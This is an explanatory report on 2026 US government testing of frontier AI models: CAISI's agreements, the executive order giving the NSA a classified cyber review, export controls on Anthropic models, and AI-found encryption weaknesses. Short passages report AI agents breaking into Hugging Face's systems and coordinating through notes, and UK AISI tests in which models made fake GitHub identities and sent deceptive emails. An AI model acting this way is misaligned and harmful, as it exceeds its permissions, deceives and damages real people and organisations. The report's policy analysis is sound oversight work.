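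On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, presumably the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the government had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The centre had now announced agreements with five of the most important American developers.

CAISI could now test the three companies' models before and after release and do research with the developers. As before, developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part in the evaluations and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.

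Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST had announced only that the agreements allowed such testing. Even so, that permission was a useful addition for a centre with a mandate to lead unclassified tests. For example, an NSA specialist could try a secret attack technique on a model that CAISI had obtained, without CAISI first negotiating a new agreement.

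CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not list them or explain how it counted them. It is therefore unclear whether repeated tests of one model count separately, or whether the total includes Chinese models that CAISI tested without any agreement. NIST also did not say what developers had changed as a result of the evaluations, though it mentioned "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements.

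CAISI was far more open about Chinese models than American ones. Its reports on Chinese models gave scores, costs and weaknesses, and included American models mainly for comparison. As a result, the public could read more about the safeguards of a Chinese model than about what CAISI had found in most of the American models it tested. Secrecy about unreleased American models is understandable, because a company might stop volunteering them if CAISI published embarrassing results before launch.

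Industry liked the arrangement. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work and wanted testing to remain voluntary. But the day before the announcement, The New York Times had reported that the White House was considering an executive order on testing models before release, which could give other agencies a say in work that CAISI had so far led.

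## June 2026: two presidential directives give the NSA the deciding role

Less than a month after CAISI announced its new agreements, President Trump gave the NSA the main decision about cyber testing. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) three days later. The order created a voluntary review of commercial models with dangerous cyber abilities. The memorandum covered how the national security agencies should buy, protect and test AI for their own use.

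### Mythos Preview and the fight over who should lead

Officials had changed their minds mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic shared a preview with about 150 organisations so they could fix their software first, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called limiting access necessary because other models would probably catch up soon.

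Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models to find about 270 bugs in Firefox, and gave much of the credit to the software it had built around them. Uren (2026) notes in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that even the older Opus 4.6 had found an impressive number. Any danger threshold for models therefore depends on the tools allowed in the test.

By early May the White House was considering a safety review of new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) noted that many of the ideas had been in Biden's revoked 2023 order.

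Officials disagreed about who should run such a review. The office of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials objected that they already had one. Some argued that CAISI's evaluation system and expert staff made it better suited to the job, according to Washington Post reporting quoted by MEXC. They also feared that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. A third group, close to the industry, wanted as little review as possible.

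One person involved called the turf battle over AI a "knife fight", Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). CAISI removed the announcement of its May agreements from its website within days of publishing it. The White House had told it to, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, and The Next Web reported that nobody told the staff why.

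The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), even though its parent department, the Defense Department, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute because he worried it could slow American companies in their race with China. The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, while *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cited sources who expected the NSA to handle classified testing. The draft may have included both provisions.

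The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. It also specified that the commerce secretary would take part through the director of NIST, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

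### What section 3 of the order does

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order. Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. He divided the work as follows:

| Role | Officials |
|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury secretary; war secretary, through the NSA director; homeland security secretary, through the director of CISA |
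| Advise the builders | White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science adviser; commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Make the determination on covered models | NSA director |
| Advise the NSA director on it | National cyber director; science adviser; director of CISA; other War Department officials, as appropriate |

NIST staff can advise on how to build a good test, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult them about the result. The Treasury has no named role in the determination either, although its secretary is listed first among the officials who build the test. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, and his clash with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was getting worse by mid-June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

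Section 3(a) is ambiguous about what the NSA director determines. Officials must "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, this means the director only sets the threshold. Most commentators, including the law firm Ropes & Gray, took it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold. Their reading is more practical, because someone has to compare each model with the threshold and no other official has that task.

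Under section 3(b), developers may volunteer for three things:

- asking the government whether a model under development is covered
- giving the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners"
- working with the government to choose those partners, which would get early access to improve the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days in the second item come before the release to partners, such as banks or power companies, although several news reports described them as coming before public release. The public might have to wait much longer, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. The order also has no rule for a company that wants to go straight to the public, which would have no partner release to count back from. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered the government one week would still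 meet the terms.

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, intellectual property, use and disclosure. The condition on use is important because the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so. A developer that hands over such a model for testing might not want the agency to use it for spying. The order left the exact terms to the framework.

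Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore can't use the review to make a company wait for their approval. But the clause limits only section 3 and doesn't affect any powers the government has under other laws.

Trump's order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that it was unclear what resources the agencies would have for building the benchmark. The Treasury had also not specifically requested funds for another of its new tasks, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

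### One model goes through the review

Suppose a company called Harrow has trained a model called Tern. Harrow wants to give Tern to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The classified benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model that solves 60 of them is covered. These numbers and dates are invented, but the roles come from the order:

| Step | What Harrow sees | What the NSA sees | What other agencies see |
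|---|---|---|---|
| July: officials build the benchmark | Nothing, unless they choose to share it | Tasks and threshold | Treasury and CISA see their shared work; NIST sees what it needs to give advice |
| 10 August: Harrow asks whether Tern is covered | Its own test results | What Harrow supplies | Depends on the framework |
| 20 August: Tern solves 64 tasks, so the NSA director decides that it is covered | The label, and the assessment "as appropriate" | Full results | The national cyber director, science adviser and CISA see enough to advise; NIST and the Treasury have no guaranteed view |
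| 1 September: Harrow gives the government access | The terms it agreed to | Tern itself | Depends on the framework |
| 1 October: banks and hospitals get Tern | Its partners' feedback | Flaws reported to the clearinghouse | The Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, and CISA see the reported flaws |
| 1 November: public release | How the public uses Tern | The public version | The public version |

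The second step of this procedure has a gap. The government needs Tern, or at least reliable test results from it, to find out whether Tern is covered, but the access clause applies only to models that are already covered. Harrow would have to hand over the model before 1 September or run the tests for the government. If Harrow ran them, the NSA would have to show it classified tasks or rely on scores from easier, public ones.

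Harrow can also refuse to take part. The NSA could then test Tern after its release, like any other customer, and still label it a covered model. If Harrow does take part, the NSA might find in late September that Tern can break into hospital networks. Officials could then help the hospitals fix their systems, advise Harrow on better safeguards or ask Harrow to wait, but they could not use section 3 to stop the release.

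CAISI could be testing Tern at the same time if Harrow had an agreement with it. It might find that Tern gives dangerous advice on viruses, which the classified benchmark would miss. But the order didn't require the NSA to consider CAISI's findings or share its own with CAISI. The public would learn nothing until the release unless Harrow or the government chose to publish something.

### NSPM-11 leaves out Commerce

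The White House addressed NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's NSM-25, to fifteen officials, from the secretary of state to the head of the FBI, but not to the commerce secretary. The NSA director isn't listed either, because the agency comes under the war secretary, but the text gives the director tasks throughout and gives none to anyone at Commerce.

The NSA's AI Security Center, the secretaries of war and energy and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to arrange partnerships with companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These could include threat warnings, joint red-teaming, staff vetting and better data-centre security. Trump also wanted companies to get technical support like that given to defence contractors, which is close to what the center's founders intended in 2023.

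The director of national intelligence is responsible for learning about foreign AI. The intelligence agencies are to give priority to collecting and analysing information on everything from chips and models to the ways other countries use and govern AI, where these threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department is then to work out how to share the findings with allies. This task has no deadline. Under the July 2025 Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to help gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects, but NSPM-11 doesn't mention that role.

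The NSA and the director of national intelligence also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The science adviser and the national cyber director would review these methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may never become public.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says this is a real change, because Biden sent frontier model testing through NIST and Trump has brought it in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in policy for the national security agencies (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*).

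Horowitz is more accurate about the systems those agencies use themselves, because US AISI never controlled those systems. Nguyen is right that a civilian office lost influence, because Trump rescinded the testing role NSM-25 had given it.

CAISI still had its agreements with developers and Lutnick's instructions from 2025. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that Congress had not written the centre's responsibilities into law. Without a presidential memorandum behind it, CAISI depended more on the commerce secretary's support.

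### Why give the job to the NSA?

Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. He described the NSA as the place "where our real computational brains are". The agency's staff break into well-defended foreign networks and protect American ones, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work outside a laboratory. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, have had to test models on cyber ranges without active defenders.

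The NSA also knows which flaws foreign hackers are using. Two models might get the same score because each found ten flaws in a piece of software. If one of those flaws was already being exploited by Chinese hackers, that result would be more urgent, but civilian testers wouldn't know. Classifying the benchmark also makes it harder for adversaries to work out which attacks the government can detect.

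Secure computers are another advantage. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies, according to a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agencies wanted the chips to make full use of the latest models, and the same machines could run tests on secret material.

These reasons support involving the NSA more strongly than they support letting it decide. Himes was talking about access to "the most capable hacking tools", which would help the agency use AI as well as test it, and he wanted a role for Commerce too. Uren similarly concluded that the government should draw on the intelligence agencies' expertise without putting them in charge of assessing models. CAISI's agreements already allowed testing in classified settings, and NSA specialists had helped civilian testers through TRAINS since 2024. A civilian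 office could have led the review with their help, if the NSA was willing to share what it knew.

### The case against the NSA

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that only half of the scheme was voluntary. A developer could refuse to hand over a model, he wrote, but it "can't decline the label." The NSA would apply the label using a test that the company couldn't see, and a company that disagreed with the result would have no formal way to appeal. The objection sounds more serious than it is, because Section 3 doesn't attach any penalty to the label, but customers, insurers and other agencies might still treat a covered model differently.

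Ropes & Gray noted that secret criteria make planning harder for developers, because a company may not know in advance whether its next model will be covered. The government usually lets companies comment on a proposed standard, but it wouldn't do so here. The firm also warned that a voluntary framework can turn into an expected standard once most competitors have joined, and that foreign developers might get into trouble at home for giving their models to an American spy agency.

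Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was more worried about the public. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticized the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Researchers and journalists would be unable to check whether the NSA treated companies consistently. Officials would also help choose which businesses got the most capable models first, and could use that advantage to reward friends.

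The administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, which Hickok saw as a sign of things to come. Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios about these reports in a letter that month (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

Keeping the hacking tasks secret is easier to defend than withholding how many models were tested, how many were found to be covered and how long each review took.

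The review's narrow scope is a separate problem. Uren pointed out that companies also worry about models helping to make chemical and biological weapons, which is outside the NSA's expertise. Making the benchmark public would not address this, because it measures only cyber abilities. The order also does not cover models that act against their users' wishes in ways unrelated to hacking.

The Congressional Research Service named three other ways the scheme could miss something: major developers might decline to join, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short. It added that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for hackers. CAISI would face the same risk if it held that material, so the risk is a reason for good security rather than for a different tester.

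### OpenAI asks for a civilian evaluator

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which would make CAISI the main institution for testing frontier models. It says the centre should have a basis in law, its own funding and a director who reports to the commerce secretary or another senior official. The national security agencies would provide staff and data, and the centre would get access to classified computers. Its tests would cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks and loss of control as well as hacking.

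Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and developers would have to publish its findings and their response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Politico that CAISI already had the "sophisticated testing" needed, and that the company would try to persuade Trump to give CAISI the job. He also wanted clearer criteria for when a model would reach the NSA's threshold. But SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had praised the order, writing that it "gets the balance right".

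OpenAI has an obvious interest in an evaluator that it knows well and that can't stop its products. The Institute for Security and Technology found another weakness in the compulsory test, which would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and computers because a small agency that kept missing its deadlines would hardly hold anyone back. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

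OpenAI's plan is still better than the order in that it covers more dangers and would let the public read the results. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, also supported it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was the way to keep the process from becoming a licensing regime. His reasoning is plausible, because outsiders can more easily see when officials who work in the open begin to demand approval. But OpenAI's plan would make the tests compulsory, and in that respect it is closer to a licence than anything in section 3.

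### Commerce restricts an Anthropic model

On 12 June, ten days after Trump had ruled out using the new review as a licensing system, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

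The letter was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from American users, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American hospitals and companies.

An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

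Evaluators could have helped settle this by trying the same method on several companies' models and comparing what it unlocked. Uren had argued in May that the government should examine how well safeguards held up, because companies might exaggerate how strong their safeguards were to sell more. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government published neither the letter nor the reason for it at the time. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic's models were unusually easy to misuse, and some suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon.

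The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Its officials often send private letters of this kind to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rules against every foreigner in every country, or for treating access to a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

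On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The contrast with the order's voluntary review is striking:

| | Voluntary review under EO 14409 | Export-control letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NSA director determines what is covered | Commerce secretary |
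| Basis for action | Classified benchmark of cyber abilities | Reported way round the models' safeguards |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes, it can withhold access | No, though it can apply for a licence |
| Effect on release | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model | Immediate ban on unlicensed foreign access |
| Way to object | None in the order | Negotiation or a lawsuit |

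Commerce, which had only an advisory role in the review, had therefore used a much stronger power than any the order gave the NSA. This power belonged to Commerce's export-control officials, not to CAISI. In fairness, the review framework wasn't due until August, so on 12 June those officials had no finished procedure for handling a sudden warning about a model. But the letter also made it riskier for companies to refuse government requests. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance with the order.

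An early example came on 26 June, when another developer showed the government what its new models could do and then, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of trusted partners. The company called this a "short-term step". It was free to refuse, but it had just seen Commerce's letter take a competitor's best models off the market.

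## August to December 2026: the NSA reviews models in secret

Officials finished the framework for the new review by 1 August, Trump's deadline, but the White House then decided not to publish it. The hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework itself isn't. An unnamed White House official said only that the government didn't have to "broadcast" every unclassified document, according to The Next Web. The White House still hadn't released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what the public knows about how the review works therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

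### Who has seen the framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. According to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, they jointly asked for freedom to keep running A/B tests while developing a model. (An A/B test gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results.) The White House agreed. So three of the companies whose models the government would review helped shape the rules before most other developers knew what they were.

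On 4 August officials met a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Nolan also reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, whereas Campus Technology noted that the White House had announced no agreements and no participant had publicly described one. It is unclear which companies have signed up.

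These are the reported terms:

| Question | Reported answer | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk | Press reports; Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either phrase |
| What about open-weight models? | Apparently left out | Anonymous sources |
| When do companies hand a model over? | As close to launch as possible | Press reports |
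| Who runs the review? | Officials from across the administration, not one agency | Press reports |
| Where do they keep the model? | In high-security facilities that log all access; the company's own staff may have limited use of it | Axios reporting cited by Nolan |
| What do NIST and CISA do? | Undecided in August | Campus Technology |

Testing a model close to launch shows officials nearly the same abilities and safeguards that customers will get, but a model can do damage before then. OpenAI had recently confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Its researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents working on security tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review that begins a few weeks before launch would come too late to prevent this kind of failure. Limiting the staff's use of the model would help,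 but only during the review.

Smaller developers worry most about how the review will treat open-weight models. Some companies that publish their weights don't know whether they can submit a model. Being left out would spare these companies some delay, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The largest companies already have security teams and contacts in Washington, which makes a classified review easier for them.

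Leaving out American open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can change or withdraw a closed model after release, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open-weight models. Excluding Chinese open-weight models does less harm, because American testers can download them after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and their developers would be unlikely to offer them for testing before then.

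Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for a public framework. They wanted to know which agencies would decide whether a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They also argued that unpredictable limits on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

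### Access, staff and money

The NSA's deputy director called in August for access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reported. The review is voluntary, so the agency cannot require developers to give it that access. The call also went beyond the reported framework, which covers only the most capable closed models. There is a good practical reason to want broader access, because a model that seems ordinary overall may be unusually good at hacking.

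The government had seen some models before the framework was ready. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Neither example shows how much of the testing the NSA did or what it found.

The NSA's capacity to review models is also hard to measure. VandeHei notes that tens of thousands of people work at Fort Meade, the Maryland compound where the agency has its headquarters, but most of them presumably do other things. The stated mission of the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center doesn't obviously include reviewing commercial models, so it is unclear which part of the agency does the reviews.

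The agency's budget is classified. The nearest public figure is the $9 billion for AI chips, which covers several spy agencies and doesn't separate testing from other uses.

### The encryption warnings

The best-documented example of the NSA's dealings with developers concerns encryption. Websites, banks and messaging apps use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and prove who they are. This kind of cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one widely used system, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but an attacker has to work out the primes from their product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker has to work out that number from the result. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so since 2024 NIST has been publishing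 "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

A mathematical weakness doesn't always lead to a usable attack. The best known general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If an AI model found one that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to run it. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need only two weeks. The public doesn't know how close the real discoveries are to usable attacks.

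According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

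VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies did pause. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, in a story carried as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The public statements came after months of private discussion:

| Date (2026) | Event | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Developers and the administration discuss the progress privately | VandeHei, without a named source |
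| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | One anonymous source, in Geo News |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | Two anonymous sources, in Geo News |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Published research |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for faster upgrades; three agencies say there is no immediate and widespread threat | Official statements |
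| 3 December | NIST tells organisations to speed up their plans | Official statement |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found weaknesses in existing encryption | Companies' joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering new restrictions on the research | Two anonymous sources |

In its release of 2 December, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to list the encryption they rely on and replace the vulnerable parts. It gave priority to encryption built into hardware, because this may be impossible to change after purchase. Waiting is risky even if no attack works yet, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Trump had ordered a faster move to post-quantum encryption in June, before the developers' discoveries became public.

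The NSA credited "frontier SI companies" with the discoveries but did not name the companies or the affected algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Without those details, it was easy to confuse the secret findings with the research Anthropic had published two days earlier. Independent cryptographers had judged that the published method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

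OpenAI and Anthropic cleared up part of the confusion with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

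### What the developers did and what the NSA did

The developers' researchers found these weaknesses and told the government. No public account credits the NSA's testers with finding them, although codebreaking is the agency's specialty. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in their statement of 2 December that they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". The NSA probably has the mathematicians to check such an assessment, but the public evidence doesn't show how much they checked.

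The agency turned a private warning into practical instructions quickly enough to surprise the companies. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert who is deeply suspicious of the agency, still calls it the most useful source of technical information on the matter (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). This is good evidence that the agency can use what developers tell it, but weak evidence that it could have found the problem without them.

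The timing also shows a limit of the review, because the developers found the weaknesses with unreleased models and chose when to report them. If they had waited until a model was nearly ready to launch, as the framework reportedly allows, the NSA might have learned of the weaknesses months later. OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported them "promptly", but outsiders can't check this because the companies won't publish exactly when they found them.

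Intelligence director Jay Clayton called on companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in the White House Accord. Six American companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Self-reporting worked reasonably well here, but this was a favourable case. Reporting a weakness in everyone's encryption can help a company's customers and show how strong its model is. A company has less reason to report that its own safeguards are failing. Two companies had also made similar discoveries independently, so the NSA could still have heard from one if the other had stayed silent.

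### The pause and the rules that may follow

A pause gives defenders time to upgrade and reduces how much dangerous research a spy could steal. It works only if others don't make the same discoveries in the meantime, and Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory, perhaps in China, could do the same.

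One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is a little misleading, because the pause affected one field of research and not the company's general progress. But the pause also hurts defenders. In their joint statement, the companies argued for continued testing because finding weaknesses early gives people time to fix them. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

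The NSA is considering further measures and has shown proposals to AI companies, according to Geo News. Under the proposals, people in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant codebreaking result first. Companies would also have to make it harder for customers to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them, and the NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions.

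A guaranteed first look would make the agency less dependent on developers' goodwill. Clearances would be harder to apply, because American AI companies employ experts from many countries. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has nevertheless defended the government's right to decide who sees such research.

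### Secrecy and guesswork

The NSA kept secret both the weak algorithm's name and the method of attacking it. The name would show attackers where to look, and the method would save them the work of finding it. But in its guidance, the agency told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government hadn't approved for its own use, including some that websites widely use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. From this list, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers.

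Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that the elliptic curve P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. A skilled attacker could also use these clues to identify the algorithm, so hiding its name probably gave less protection than hiding the method of attack.

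The uncertainty caused a sharp fall in Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, and led an American official to reassure people that "bank accounts are not being drained" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*). Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Soghoian warns that organisations that upgrade in a panic will spend more and may knock important systems offline.

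NIST sets civilian encryption standards, but its only statement came late on 3 December and named no algorithms. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, already knew of the weaknesses.

The agencies could have said more without helping attackers much. For example, they could have said at the start that the secret findings were separate from Anthropic's published research and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said both things three days later, after consulting the government, without revealing any method.

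### Did the government reject any models?

VandeHei compares the NSA's work to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but names no models, companies, dates or sources. If officials used the review to forbid a release, they went beyond the June order, which does not authorize mandatory preclearance.

VandeHei may instead have been counting events outside the review, such as June's export controls on Anthropic's models, another developer's limited release that month or September's hold on giving new models to UK AISI. Or officials could have "rejected" a model only for the government's own use, which would not stop others from buying it.

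Most likely, officials asked for changes or delays and the companies agreed. This fits VandeHei's wording, in which "the administration" rejected models and the NSA only "occasionally slows" them. The order doesn't forbid such requests, and a company may find them hard to refuse because the government also controls contracts, research funding and export licences, as Campus Technology notes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had complained in August of a "de facto licensing regime".

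Informal requests also leave companies and their customers with less protection than a formal ban would. In June an Anthropic customer could sue because Commerce had issued a written order. When a company quietly agrees to delay a model, its customers may never learn there was a request to challenge. The government could publish how many models it has asked companies to delay, and the legal power behind each request, without revealing hacking techniques.

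### Is the NSA the only agency that can do this?

VandeHei also gives no source for the claim that only the NSA can test top models and handle an encryption crisis, but points to the advanced cyber technology and codebreaking at Fort Meade. These are strong reasons to want the agency's help with encryption, but not with biology or loss of control.

Even the encryption case involved a wider range of skills. Researchers at two companies found the secret weaknesses, independent cryptographers assessed Anthropic's published attack within days, and NIST assessed it separately. The NSA's advantage is that it can compare a new discovery with secret knowledge of what its own and foreign codebreakers can already do.

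In July UK AISI, a British civilian body, red-teamed Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring. Its testers were skilled enough to run top models and find dangerous behaviour, but they hadn't contained it. The NSA's experience of running secure networks would help any civilian tester.

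## April to November 2026: the Commerce centre loses leaders, public reports and independence of reporting

The Commerce centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April and lost the job four days later, when the White House intervened. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Whether a former Anthropic employee should judge the company's models and those of its rivals was a fair question, but officials could have settled it before appointing him.

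Chris Fall took over about a week after the news of Burns's removal. According to MeriTalk, Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned on 20 July, twelve days before the framework for the new review was due.

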